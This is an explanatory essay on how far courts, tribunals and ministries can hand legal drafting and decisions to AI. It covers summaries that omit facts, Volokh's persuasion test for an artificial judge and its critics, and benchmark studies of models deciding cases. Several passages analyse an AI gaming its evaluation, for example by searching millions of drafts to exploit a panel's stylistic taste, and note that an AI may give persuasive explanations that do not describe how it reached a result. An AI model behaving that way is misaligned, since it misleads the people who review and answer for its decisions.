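# Trusting AI to Draft or Decide Legal and Policy Questions, and How Much Scrutiny That Needs

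## What is handed over when AI drafts or decides

Courts, tribunals and government agencies settle legal questions mainly through adjudication and policy making. In adjudication, an official decides one person's case by finding the facts, applying the law and choosing an outcome, as when a judge rules on a tax dispute or a caseworker refuses an asylum claim. In policy making, a ministry or agency writes rules, such as regulations, that will govern many later cases. Both consist largely of reading long documents and writing new ones, and officials have begun to give parts of this work to AI systems. More than 60% of the 112 US federal judges who answered a recent survey reported using at least one AI tool, according to *From Process to Evidence* (2026). *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) looked at international practice and found no court system that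 had replaced its judges with AI. Estonia's justice ministry has publicly denied that it is developing an "AI judge".

Most of the tools are large language models, AI systems that are trained on text and produce text in reply to instructions and documents. Someone types an instruction, perhaps to summarise a set of witness statements, and attaches the documents. The model calculates how likely each possible next word or part of a word is, adds one, and repeats the calculation with the longer text until the draft is complete. It does not look up the answer in a law report during this procedure. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), written for judges in England and Wales, warns that a public chatbot's output is the most likely combination of words, which may not be the most accurate answer. Many legal products also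 search a database and give the model the passages they find, but the model still writes the draft by predicting words.

### The steps of a decision

To decide a case, a judge reads the file, finds the facts, identifies the governing law, applies it, chooses among the outcomes it allows and writes reasons. Law students learn a shorter formula of issue, rule, application and conclusion. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, point out that this formula has no step for the facts, although assessing evidence takes up a significant part of any trial.

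At the reading stage, a model can summarise documents, build a chronology and list which exhibit supports which claim. Finding facts is harder to hand over. A model can show that two statements contradict each other, but training on legal texts does not help it establish whether someone was in a particular place at a particular time. When the evidence does not settle a fact, the judge needs the rules on burden of proof to determine who loses. Linna and Linna note that these rules are often complex and unwritten.

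To identify the law that applies, a judge must find the version of the statute in force when the events happened and check whether a special law displaces the general one. The judge must also consider precedents, which are earlier rulings that guide later courts. Precedents can bind courts in common law countries such as England and the United States, while in continental Europe a consistent line of rulings strongly influences courts without formally binding them. Models can search this material quickly, though not always well. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean test of 13 models on four court tasks, found that picking the relevant precedents out of a list was the hardest task.

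Applying the law means explaining why the facts of a case do or do not meet the legal test, and a model will argue either side on request. Even after that, the law often allows more than one outcome. Lawyers call this room for choice "discretion".

A British tax case shows how a judge can divide the steps of a decision between himself and AI. In the First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), eleven appellants, with about £15 million at stake, wanted the tax authority to disclose five categories of documents. Judge Christopher McNall used AI to summarise the papers, treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He did not use it for legal research, and he wrote that he weighed the arguments and decided the terms of the order entirely himself. He ordered a new search for two categories, narrowed two others in what he called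 a middle course between the parties, and refused the fifth. He thought the case suited AI because it depended on written submissions and required no finding about anyone's honesty, both features that many cases lack.

Written reasons let the losing party see why they lost and give a higher body something to examine on appeal. But a model can produce fluent reasons for almost any outcome. Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, observes that even the designers of these systems have only a vague sense of how the systems reach a particular conclusion, so a well-written justification may not describe how the outcome came about.

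### Rules, standards and hard cases

How much judgment a step needs depends on the wording of the law. A rule fixes the result in advance, while a standard leaves a judgment to be made. The US Social Security system uses both for late appeals. A person refused disability benefit has 60 days to appeal, according to the law firm page Greeman Toomey's *How Social Security Determines Good Cause*. This deadline is a rule, and software can count the days. A late appeal can still go ahead if the claimant shows "good cause", which is a standard. The Social Security Administration's *Good cause for missing the deadline to request review* (1980) directs officials to consider what kept the claimant from acting in time, whether the agency misled them, whether they misunderstood a change in the law, and whether they had any physical, mental, educational or linguistic limitation. It gives nine examples,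 including serious illness and a notice that never arrived, but allows for other reasons.

The difference matters to legislators when they authorise automation. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), from the Australian office that drafts federal legislation, separates decisions on objective criteria from decisions that call for judgement, such as whether someone is a "fit and proper person" or has made reasonable efforts. It lists among its concerns that a system may apply predetermined criteria inflexibly where the law requires a decision on the merits of each case. Software that accepted only the nine listed excuses for a late appeal would do this, turning a standard into a rule that no legislator had approved.

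Many decisions under a standard are easy. A claimant who was unconscious for the whole 60 days has good cause on any reading. A hard case is one on which competent lawyers disagree, so there is no agreed correct answer to test a model against.

### The steps of a regulation

Officials who write a regulation define a problem, choose aims, weigh costs, write the text and answer public comments. For the good-cause provision, they had to decide how far to favour finality over leniency, how many extra hearings the agency could afford, and whether to make the list of excuses exhaustive or leave it open.

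A model can help at every stage of policymaking by collecting complaints that suggest a problem, setting out options, tabulating cost estimates, drafting clauses and sorting thousands of comments by theme. But evidence alone can't settle how much hardship to accept for the sake of a firm deadline. If officials ask for a draft before they have agreed on aims, the draft will contain some answer to that question, and they may not notice that they never discussed it. Sorting comments by theme can also hide an objection that only one letter raised.

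Linna and Linna report that the EU has started to assess AI for its legislation editing software. *Tale of Two Automated States* predicts that the larger challenge will come from changes in how governments design policy and choose between options, such as the use of "digital twins", data-driven copies of real environments. A badly drafted regulation affects everyone to whom officials apply it, whereas a wrong ruling harms the parties to one case, who can usually appeal.

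### Five levels of delegation

Officials can hand over more or less of this work:

1. Searching and summarising. In trials that the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes, one tool summarised asylum interview transcripts and another searched for country policy information. Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, called the summary tool an aid that caseworkers cannot use to decide a claim.
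2. Drafting. A judge decides that an appeal fails and has a model write out the reasons. An advisory committee to New York's courts takes the view that a judge may delegate drafting, but not judgment, as *From Process to Evidence* reports.
3. Recommending. Some US judges receive a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear, and then decide on release themselves. Most of these scores come from older statistical formulas rather than language models.
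4. Deciding subject to appeal. A computer system refuses a benefit claim, and the claimant can ask an official or tribunal to replace the refusal. In Australia a system that makes decisions under legislation needs express legislative authority, according to OPC.
5. Deciding finally. This remains imaginary in the courts. Scenarios collected in *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026) include AI judges that issue binding rulings.

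Value choices can arise well below the top of this list. A risk score starts as a probability, and someone must choose the cutoff for "high risk". Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, ask whether a 35% chance of reoffending should qualify, and whether violent crimes need a lower threshold. Statistics can show how many wrong detentions and wrong releases each threshold produces, but not which mix is acceptable.

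An AI's official level of authority may also differ from its actual one. Suttle describes an arbitration service that the American Arbitration Association launched in 2026. The AI leads, and a human reviews and validates its output. Whether the AI is recommending or deciding depends on what is done by the reviewer, the person who has authority to change or reject the output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about *SCHUFA*, a European case on credit scoring. The lender adopted the score without further assessment, so the score legally counted as the decision.

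### Why a summary already shapes the decision

Summarising needs care even though it looks like the safest task to delegate, as a late benefits appeal shows. A hypothetical claimant files on day 75, fifteen days late. The agency's instructions to staff provide for a written statement of the reasons (Social Security Administration, 2023), and she submits two pages. She writes that her sister was in hospital for the first three weeks, that she phoned the agency before the deadline and came away believing she should wait for a form, and that she reads little English. A model condenses this to one sentence: the claimant filed late because her sister was in hospital for the first three weeks of the appeal period. The summary omits the phone call and her limited English.

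The sentence accurately reports something she said. An official who reads only that sentence will probably refuse, since she had more than five weeks left after the hospital stay. But the telephone call bears on whether the agency misled her, and officials must consider her poor English. Either might excuse the delay. Recognizing that the call matters requires knowing that misleading advice can amount to good cause, so whoever selects the facts is already applying the standard. The official still signs the decision, but without some of the relevant facts.

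The gap in the summary is an omission, which means that a relevant fact, authority or argument is missing and nothing in the text reveals it. A fabrication, often called a hallucination, is a source, quotation or fact that a model has invented. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a US federal court order that cited a nonexistent appellate decision and quoted invented legislative text, after which the appeal court moved the case to another judge. A reviewer can expose a fabricated case by looking it up, but has to go back to the file to find an omission.

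Models are also poor at noticing omissions. *TriBench-Ko* tested them on judging prepared statements, some with invented material added and some with a legally essential element removed. GPT-5.4, the best model overall, scored 0.933 out of 1 on the fabrication items but 0.533 on the omission items, close to what random guessing would score on an evenly split yes/no test. In one item, a smaller model accepted a summary that correctly said a contract was void for lack of mental capacity but left out the evidence for that finding and the Supreme Court's answer to the lower court. The test does not measure how often models leave things out of summaries they write, and newer models may do better. Still, the results are a reason not to rely on a second model to find the gaps in a first model's summary.

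The facts an AI summary leaves out can depend on the role of the person requesting it. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had two models summarise 200 Swiss Federal Supreme Court decisions for different roles, such as judge, prosecutor and defence lawyer. The criminal judgments averaged 2,940 words, and one model's summaries averaged 337 when no role was specified. Summaries for different roles differed systematically in the facts they included, even where the instructions asked for balance. Some of the difference was intended, since the defence lawyer's summary was supposed to favour the defence. Other models also did much of the scoring. Still, a court that receives a summary prepared for one party should expect it to omit different facts than a summary prepared for a judge would.

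Real caseworkers face the same problem. *Asylum*, a parliamentary answer from the Home Office, reports that specialists checked the department's asylum summaries before the pilot and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or missing information. Those checks were done for a trial, and an office that skipped them to save time would pass the faulty summaries on.

Two tendencies in reviewers make a faulty summary more harmful. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Anchoring is the influence of a first figure, view or draft on a later judgment. For example, an official who first reads about the sister may then read the full statement looking for details about her. The English guidance requires judges always to read the underlying documents, which protects against omissions but uses up some of the time the summary saved.

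### Correctness, fair process and answerability

Suppose the official finds the missing facts and accepts the late appeal. That result is correct if it fits the facts and the law. The count of days has a definite answer, but competent lawyers may disagree about whether there was good cause. Evidence about correctness can also measure different things. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish how well a tool predicts by itself, how it compares with an unaided judge, and how its advice affects a judge's decisions. A tool may beat judges in a direct comparison and still not improve their decisions, for instance because they routinely disregard its advice.

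A process can be unfair even when its result is correct. A decision-maker should hear both sides before deciding and, as Suttle adds, be open to persuasion by them. A claimant who never sees the summary of her own statement cannot correct it, which is unfair even if her claim was weak and the refusal was right. A legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration-law information service, raised this objection to the Home Office tools, because asylum seekers do not receive the output and, as its writers understood it, are not even told that AI is used.

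Somebody must also answer for the decision, which means explaining it, correcting it if it is wrong and taking the blame. Judge McNall accepted this when he noted that the decision "has my name at the end". In Australia, according to OPC, a law that authorises automated decisions must nominate a natural person who is ultimately responsible, typically a minister or the head of an agency, and the law then treats the system's decision as that person's own. The claimant knows whom to hold responsible, but the person named may never have seen her file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore also calls for evidence that whoever adopted a recommendation exercised judgement and could in fact have overridden it.

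## Arguments from legal theory for and against an artificial judge

A rule that a human must exercise judgement in every case excludes an artificial judge, however good its rulings are. Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, thinks such a rule is hard to defend. In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) argued that if a program's opinions persuade expert readers at least as often as human judges' opinions do, society should in principle accept the program as a judge. He wrote before models could draft a usable opinion and presented the essay as a thought experiment. Models now draft opinions routinely, so his argument has practical uses, and many of the objections in legal theory concern one of its premises.

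### The persuasion test

The argument has four premises:

1. Output matters and method does not. A program that diagnoses illness reliably is a good diagnostician, whether or not anyone calls it intelligent, and the same goes for a program that writes sound opinions.
2. The standard is the average human in the job. A self-driving car only has to match ordinary drivers. A program for a supreme court would have to match experienced appellate judges.
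3. Persuasion is the measure of quality. Readers disagree about which opinions are fair, wise or correct, but each reader can tell whether an opinion convinced them.
4. Reliable assistants earn promotion. A law firm checks a junior lawyer's drafts one by one until it trusts her judgment, then makes her a partner and largely stops checking. A court could do the same with a program whose drafts its judges almost never revised.

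Volokh calls his procedure the modified John Henry test, after the folk hero who raced a steam drill. In the version for legal briefs, ten lawyers write ten briefs each and the program writes briefs on the same issues. Ten retired judges then say which briefs persuade them most, without knowing who wrote them. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average lawyer. The version for judges uses judicial opinions instead of briefs.

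To act as a judge, a program that writes briefs also has to choose a side. Volokh proposes that it write the best opinion it can for every outcome open to the court, then issue the one the panel would find most persuasive. In the late benefits appeal, it would write one opinion accepting the appeal and one refusing it, and issue the more persuasive one.

He measures fact-finding by accuracy instead. The contestants watch recordings of witnesses in cases where the organisers already know the truth, perhaps from evidence that came to light later. He uses persuasion only for questions of law and its application, where he doubts that there are correct answers to check against.

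### Does the method matter?

Kerr and Mathen (2014), in *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot*, ask what would follow if the head of the US Supreme Court turned out to be a machine. In passages that Volokh quotes, they draw on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that following a rule means taking part in a social practice and treating the rule as binding. They find it hard to imagine a machine as a true participant in such a practice, because it has had no childhood and shares no social history with the people it judges.

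Volokh replies by imagining two judges. Judge Hal applies legal rules that programmers have given it. Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against precedent. If the panel finds Robby's opinions more consistent with the law than Hal's, Volokh sees no reason to prefer Hal.

That is a good answer for cases like the ones in the test. It is weaker for new kinds of case, because knowing how someone reasons helps predict what they will do. A judge who excuses a late appeal because the agency gave misleading advice by phone will probably excuse the next claimant, who got the same advice by email. A program's written reasons support such predictions only if they reflect what produced the outcome. Volokh accepts that they may not, because he wants the most persuasive explanation for the result rather than a true account of how the program reached it. He adds that human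 judges often cannot tell why they decided as they did. He may be right, but that is a reason to be cautious about human explanations too, and it doesn't make the program's more trustworthy.

### Whether persuasion shows correctness

Volokh says that probably the most controversial claim in his essay is that a program that can persuade well can also judge well. He argues that a reader who is truly persuaded by a ruling believes it is right, so it would be odd for that reader to accept ruling after ruling and still call the program a bad judge. He adds that his evaluators would be retired judges with decades of practice in resisting skilled advocates.

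Still, experts can be persuaded by an opinion that is wrong. One skilled opinion might convince a reader that the late appeal should succeed, and another might convince a different reader that it should fail, but at most one of them can be correct. Comparing the two opinions, as the program does, is better than reading only one, but the comparison can favour whichever side is easier to write up. An opinion against the appeal can point to the missed deadline, while an opinion for it has to explain in detail how a confusing phone call excuses the delay.

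Searching through many drafts makes this worse. Suppose an opinion's score is its legal merit plus points for style, and accepting the appeal has a merit of 6 while refusing it has a merit of 5. If the program finds wording worth 3 extra points for refusal but only 1 for acceptance, it refuses the appeal by 8 to 7. A program that tries a million drafts is much more likely to exploit the panel's taste like this than a human judge who writes one or two, so a score that was a fair guide to the quality of human opinions may be a poor guide to the program's.

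Omissions are another problem. An opinion that refuses the appeal and mentions only the sister's illness can be entirely convincing to someone who has not read the file. During the test, rival opinions on the same case would probably mention the phone call, and an alert panel would notice the difference. Once the program decides real cases, it writes the only opinion, so readers can't find the omission by comparing opinions.

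Volokh concedes a related weakness in the test. When an opinion depends on predicting the effects of a legal rule, a program might persuade the panel only because the panel makes the same bad predictions. He still considers the test the best measure available. That may be true for hard cases, though passing then shows only that experts find the program's opinions acceptable. But many legal questions have settled answers, such as whether a precedent exists or which version of a statute was in force. Testers can check those answers directly, as Volokh proposes for facts, and should count a persuasive wrong answer as a failure.

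### Averages and promotion

Comparing a program with real judges is fairer than comparing it with a perfect judge. But a good average can hide rare, serious mistakes. If a program badly mishandles one case in a hundred, a test of ten randomly chosen cases has about a 90% chance (0.99^10) of including none of those failures. Different judges also tend to make different mistakes, whereas one program can repeat the same mistake in every court that uses it.

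Volokh recognises that a single program might hear all the cases in a jurisdiction, so an attacker would gain far more from hacking it than from bribing one judge. Litigants who discovered a glitch could also word their filings to trigger it. To guard against error in factual decisions, he suggests that several independently designed programs vote. This protects against a flaw in one design, but less against one that all the programs picked up from similar training text.

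Another problem with the promotion analogy is that a new partner is the same person who wrote the drafts, while software changes. Bloomberg Law's *AI Can Assist Human Judges But It Can't Replace Them Yet* reports a warning from one speaker, Forrest, about "model drift", in which a system built to reflect human values evolves in ways its designers would find deeply problematic. Volokh would rerun the test about every three years, when courts replace one program with the next. A model updated every few months would need testing far more often. Volokh also wonders whether appeals would still be necessary, since much the same program might hear them. Without appeals, a court would lose one of its main ways of finding out that the promotion had been a mistake.

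### Equal treatment and access

The case for an artificial judge rests on consistency as well as persuasion. People with identical cases should get identical results, yet the outcome often depends on which judge they get. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call this unwanted variation "noise", as distinct from bias, which pushes decisions in one direction. They describe a study in which 208 US federal judges considered the same 16 hypothetical criminal cases and agreed unanimously on prison in only three.

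Irrelevant events can affect decisions too. Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, cites a study by Eren and Mocan that found judges in one US state gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after a prominent college football team lost unexpectedly. Pasquale accepts this evidence even though he opposes replacing lawyers and judges with software.

Volokh expects a program to use discretion more consistently than people do. Testers can also give a program the same case twice, changing only the defendant's race, and make sure it keeps no memory of the first version, which they cannot do reliably with a human judge.

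A consistent judge would also be predictable. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, imagines a country founded in 2030 where human legislators write the laws and a state model called "Judge.AI" applies them. The model can also tell people beforehand how it would rule. He thinks textualists, who hold that judges should follow the words of a statute, ought to welcome this. A shopkeeper could benefit from knowing whether a clause in a lease was lawful before she signed it. But the advice is useful only if the same version of the model later hears the case and the facts turn out as she described them.

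Consistency can also spread a mistake. If one judge in ten wrongly refuses to consider a claimant's poor English, about a tenth of the affected claimants suffer, and the conflicting rulings give an appeal court a reason to step in. A single program making the same mistake would harm all of them, with no conflicting rulings to draw attention to it. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein recommend less drastic remedies for noise, such as guidelines and having several people judge a case independently before comparing views. A model could provide one of those independent opinions and alert a judge when her decision looks unusual, without deciding the case.

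The other practical argument is about access. A claimant who waits two years for a benefits hearing goes without the money for that time, even if she wins. Others never bring their cases because they cannot afford a lawyer. Volokh thinks technology is realistically the only way to sharply widen access to such expensive services, and that a mediocre AI lawyer may be better than none.

Pasquale accepts some of this. He approves of using a chatbot to issue fishing licences, and he describes software that helps people seal their juvenile records as one of the most promising uses of legal automation. He worries about products that mislead users about their rights and have terms of service that block claims for compensation. He also observes that the worse people currently do a job, the better a robot looks. A government that understaffs its tribunals strengthens the case for AI, so a fair comparison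 should include the cost of hiring more adjudicators.

The access argument is strongest when the realistic alternative is no decision, or when both sides freely choose a cheap, quick one. Volokh expects AI to be tried first in arbitration, by businesses that consent to it. In a public tribunal, how much to delegate depends on what causes the delay. If cases are waiting because judges lack time to write up their reasons, help with drafting may clear the backlog.

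### A judge who could stand in the dock

Some critics would reject an artificial judge even if it passed every test. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves, and that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. A juror who convicts a stranger of drunk driving could be on trial herself next year, and knowing this gives her a reason to think "there but for the grace of God". They see this kind of judgment as a form of self-rule, and criminal jury trials as its clearest example.

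Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) later added an argument about mercy in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*. They say that exchangeable roles make mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that no one can automate mercy even in principle. They would keep some human judgment even if machines did better by every measure of results, so a machine's good performance on tests could not rebut their argument.

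One reply is that exchangeable roles are valuable because of what they achieve, such as restraint and concern for the accused, and that an artificial judge might achieve the same things in another way. Volokh similarly wants compassionate judgments, which a panel can recognise, and doesn't think they have to come from a compassionate judge. This reply works for mercy if mercy is a lighter result in suitable cases, since a program can produce that. But if mercy is one person's choice to spare another whom she could have punished, a program that reduces sentences under certain conditions is only applying a more generous policy.

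Judges and defendants are also less able to trade places than the objection suggests. A salaried judge is unlikely ever to file a late claim for disability benefits, and a caseworker cannot seek asylum from her own country. The objection is therefore strongest in criminal trials, where the law applies to jurors and defendants alike, and much weaker in disputes over which documents a tax authority must disclose.

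### Reasons and answerability

The philosopher John Tasioulas argues that the debate about artificial judges focuses too much on outputs and too little on process. He thinks a losing party also has an interest in reasons that justify the result, in having someone who can answer for it, and in a relationship of reciprocity with the judge. He thinks people need to weigh possible harm to these interests in each setting, but he does not rule out replacing judges with AI.

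Pasquale makes the firmer demand that a responsible person express the reasons for a decision in language. He relies on the legal scholar Richard Fallon's distinction between views of the rule of law. On one view, law consists of clear rules that exist before anyone applies them, so software that applies them automatically is an improvement. Another view, which Fallon calls the Legal Process conception, also requires fair procedure, a reasoned explanation of how the law leads to the result in the particular case, and review by a court. A red-light camera that took a fine straight from a driver's bank account, with no chance to appeal, would fit the first view very well but fail the second.

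Much of the automation that Pasquale criticised in 2019 turned legal obligations into computer code. Large language models write ordinary prose, which answers part of his objection, but they do not provide a person who is responsible for the decision. Volokh sees a judge's oath and sense of responsibility as ways to get good results, and would rather measure the results directly. This leaves out the need for someone to answer for a bad result.

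A public body could take on some of that responsibility. The ministry that bought the program could reopen wrong decisions and pay compensation, and Australian law already treats some automated decisions as those of a named official. This works well for correcting decisions but less well for explaining them. A minister can explain why the ministry bought the system, but probably not why the system rejected a particular claimant's account. Pasquale warns that managers and bureaucrats should not be able to hide behind algorithms, and an official who can only defend the purchase is close to hiding behind one.

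### Codified justice and lock-in

Some critics worry mainly about how the legal system would change around artificial judges. *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (Re and Solow-Niederman, 2019) distinguishes equitable justice, which relies on discretionary moral judgment, from codified justice, which a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell describes as the routine application of standardised procedures to a set of facts. The paper predicts that AI will both encourage and benefit from a shift towards codified justice, because AI offers efficiency and at least the appearance of impartiality.

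If they are right, the law may change to fit what software can decide. Some American definitions of murder require that the killer acted with a "malignant heart", which calls for a moral assessment. If software could decide every other part of a murder case cheaply, this requirement might start to seem a waste of time, and reformers could replace it with something easier to measure. The evaluators on the persuasion panel would be part of the same changing culture, so they might approve of the program partly because they no longer expected what it could not do.

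Jotwell notes that codified justice is not new and that people often benefit from it. Nobody wants a judge to use moral judgment in counting the days of a 60-day deadline. The difficulty is limiting codified justice and moral judgment to the questions each one suits. Volokh suggests that an all-human "Highest Constitutional Council" could review cases about society's most important values, such as abortion, leaving the artificial court with perhaps 90% of the work. Re and Solow-Niederman warn that dividing work between humans and AI creates new challenges. One is that somebody has to notice a value choice before sending it to a human. Deciding how much hardship should excuse a late appeal is also a value choice, but it would never reach a constitutional council. Re and Solow-Niederman would prefer that government play a greater part in shaping the market for AI justice.

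Another worry is that the law will stop developing. The law professor Rebecca Crootof warns of "technological-legal lock-in", in which putting existing rules and procedures into algorithms makes them more permanent, even where humans and AI decide together. In common law countries, the law changes partly because judges extend, narrow or abandon earlier rulings. Suppose tribunals have always held that misleading advice by phone cannot excuse a late appeal, and a lawyer argues that it should. One human judge may agree, and others may follow her. A model trained on the earlier refusals may keep refusing, and its rulings may then become training data for the next model.

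Volokh thinks artificial judges could change faster than human ones, who tend to keep the values they learned decades earlier. The panel of evaluators could choose new programs every three years, in line with current attitudes. He worries that this would be too fast for a supreme court, and suggests slowing it by giving the evaluators staggered 18-year terms. So lock-in is avoidable if the panel deliberately chooses models that depart from old rulings. But change would then depend on the panel, whereas today any litigant with a good argument can start it. Volokh also admits that reliance on AI could eventually leave far fewer people who know the law well, and the evaluators would have to come from that group.

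### The law-clerk analogy

US judges already sign text written by law clerks and staff attorneys, lawyers employed to research cases and draft opinions. Volokh describes two forms of this. In the first, the judge decides the case and outlines the reasons, and the staff attorney writes them up. In the second, the staff attorney also proposes the result. At the federal appeals court for the western states, staff attorneys present some simple cases to a panel of judges with a decision already drafted. If this is acceptable, the argument goes, a court could give the same work to a model.

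| Feature | Human clerk | Model | Does the analogy hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The judge's signature gives the draft its force | The same | Yes |
| Instructions | Can write to the judge's outline | The same | Yes |
| Questions about the draft | Can say what she read, doubted and left out | Writes a new answer, which may not describe how it produced the draft | Only partly |
| Duties | Owes confidentiality and can lose her job | Has no professional duties or career; the court must rely on the vendor | No |
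| Familiarity | The judge gets to know her strengths and habits | The vendor may change the model between cases | Only if the court controls the version |
| Spread of mistakes | Usually affects one judge's cases | May affect every court that uses the model | No |
| Future lawyers | Learns skills she may later use as a judge | Leaves fewer junior posts if it replaces clerks | No |

The analogy between a law clerk and a model works best when the judge decides before the draft is written, because she has already made the main choice. It is weaker when the clerk or model proposes the result. A judge can ask a clerk whether anything in the file pointed the other way, and an honest clerk may remember a phone call that had seemed unimportant. A model can usefully search the file again when asked the same question, but the judge has to check that answer too.

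Clerks often give judges a memo recommending an outcome before the judges have read the briefs, so there is a risk of anchoring even without AI. Volokh leaves recent graduates out of his comparison because judges may supervise them especially closely. A court that compares a model to a clerk should therefore decide which kind of clerk it resembles. A new model with no record in that court is more like a recent graduate than a trusted staff attorney.

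### Drafting under review

The role-reversal objection applies mainly to final decisions by AI. A judge who decides a case herself and has a model write up the decision is still a person who could stand trial. The same is formally true of a judge who spends a minute reading a model's recommended refusal before signing it, but she has not done the judging that Brennan-Marquez and Henderson value. Whether she can answer for the decision also depends on whether she understood the case.

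Codification and lock-in are dangers at both levels. If hundreds of judges start from drafts by one model, their rulings may grow more alike in emphasis and wording, even though each judge is free to change the draft. This could standardise the law without any court having decided to do so, and an appeal court may see little disagreement to resolve.

The gap between persuasion and correctness may be wider in everyday drafting than in Volokh's test, because his panel compares several opinions on the same case without knowing who wrote them, while a busy reviewer usually sees one draft. As a partial remedy, Volokh suggests that the judge ask for a separate opinion supporting each possible outcome and read them all before choosing. This exposes weak arguments but does not reliably reveal omissions, since two opposing drafts based on the same faulty summary will both leave out the phone call.

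### Value choices in statutes and regulations

Legislators, too, approve text that others have written. In many countries, professional drafters write most government bills, and the vote gives the text its legal force. A clause would not normally be invalid just because a model wrote it. But legislators may vote for the clause without knowing that it contains a value choice.

Suppose a ministry asks a model to draft a clause on late benefits appeals. The model writes "good cause means" and lists nine excuses, so officials can't accept a tenth. They could have done so if it had written "good cause includes". An experienced human drafter would probably ask which the ministry wanted, so the ministry would know it had a choice. A model may choose one without asking, and the ministry may not notice because either version looks finished.

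When a legislature deliberately leaves a choice open by writing only "good cause" into the statute, officials have to give reasons for each decision and defend them on appeal, but nobody has to defend a choice that a drafter made without saying so.

Defenders of AI drafting can fairly reply that legislators already pass long bills they have not read, some with clauses written by lobbyists. But a committee can summon a lobbyist and ask who gains from a clause. If it asks a model what a clause was for, it gets a plausible purpose that may have played no part in the drafting.

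A legislature can therefore safely leave the wording to a model, but it should not leave value choices to one. Before the vote, the ministry could have the model list every point where different wording would change who wins or loses, and the alternatives at each. An official should then choose among them and record why. The list may also have gaps, so someone who knows the subject needs to read the draft for choices the list leaves out. Agencies have a further reason to do this, because US courts expect them to explain the choices in their regulations, and officials who never noticed a choice can only invent a reason for it afterwards.

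## Tests of models on cases with a reference answer

Volokh would have experts say whether an opinion persuades them. Most experiments so far use a simpler measure. Researchers give a model a case, let it decide alone, and compare its decision with a reference answer, the result they have chosen to treat as correct. That answer can come from a legal rule, from the rulings of real judges or from an examining board. The choice of source matters because a ruling can follow the letter of the law and still differ from what most judges would do.

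### A war-crimes appeal

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o rules as human judges do. It repeated an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges, using a real case from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. GPT-4o took the part of an appeal judge. According to *AI jako soudce*, a Czech trade-press article in Computertrends, it received the facts, the legal arguments, the relevant statute and a summary of earlier rulings, and had to uphold or overturn the lower court's decision.

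The experiment had a 2 x 2 design, with four versions of the case. The lower court's decision either agreed or conflicted with precedent, and the case papers portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically. If judges rule based on precedent, they should uphold the decision more often when it agrees with precedent. If they rule based on sympathy, their rulings should change with the portrayal of the defendant.

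GPT-4o's rulings depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment showed a similar pattern. By contrast, the defendant's portrayal influenced the federal judges, and precedent constrained them less. Posner and Saran call the model a formalist, meaning that it decides by the letter of rule and precedent and gives little weight to sympathy or consequences.

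Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges, as they describe in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they told it outright to consider sympathy. It mentioned the sympathetic facts and then dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Their post, which Claude drafted and they lightly edited, suggests that formalism is deeply embedded in GPT-4o's architecture. Failed instructions can't show that, because the habit could equally come from the model's training, which a developer can change.

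The comparison used only 31 human judges across four versions of the case, or about eight per version, so one or two unusual judges could noticeably shift a result. The sympathetic facts in this case also had no bearing on the legal issue. A late benefits claimant's serious illness is sympathetic too, but it is legally relevant under the good-cause standard, and nothing in the experiment suggests that GPT-4o would ignore it.

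### Choice of law after a car accident

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran then tested newer models on a more ordinary question. When people from one US state have an accident in another, a court must decide which state's law governs the claim. The answer can affect, for example, how much compensation the injured person receives. The test used a fictitious accident case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges for *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2024). Each judge had realistic papers and 50 minutes to decide one version of the case.

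They varied which party seemed more sympathetic, where the court sat, and in which of two states the accident happened. Wyoming courts apply the law of the place of the accident, which is a rule. South Dakota courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which is a standard. Both parties always lived in the same state, and Klerman and Spamann took South Dakota's standard to require the law of that state, according to *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French article on the study. This gave them the following reference answers:

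| Where the court sits | Accident in Kansas, both parties from Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, both parties from Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas law | Nebraska law |
| South Dakota | Nebraska law | Kansas law |

The design protects against lucky habits. Someone who always chose Kansas law, or always chose the law of the place of the accident, would be right in only half of the four combinations. Computertrends gives these results:

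| Decision-maker | Decisions that matched the reference answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The best models did far better than the judges, and neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party. Results varied widely between models. GPT-4.1 did no better than chance, while GPT-5, which OpenAI released a few months later, made no mistakes. A court therefore has to know which model a finding about "AI" came from before relying on it.

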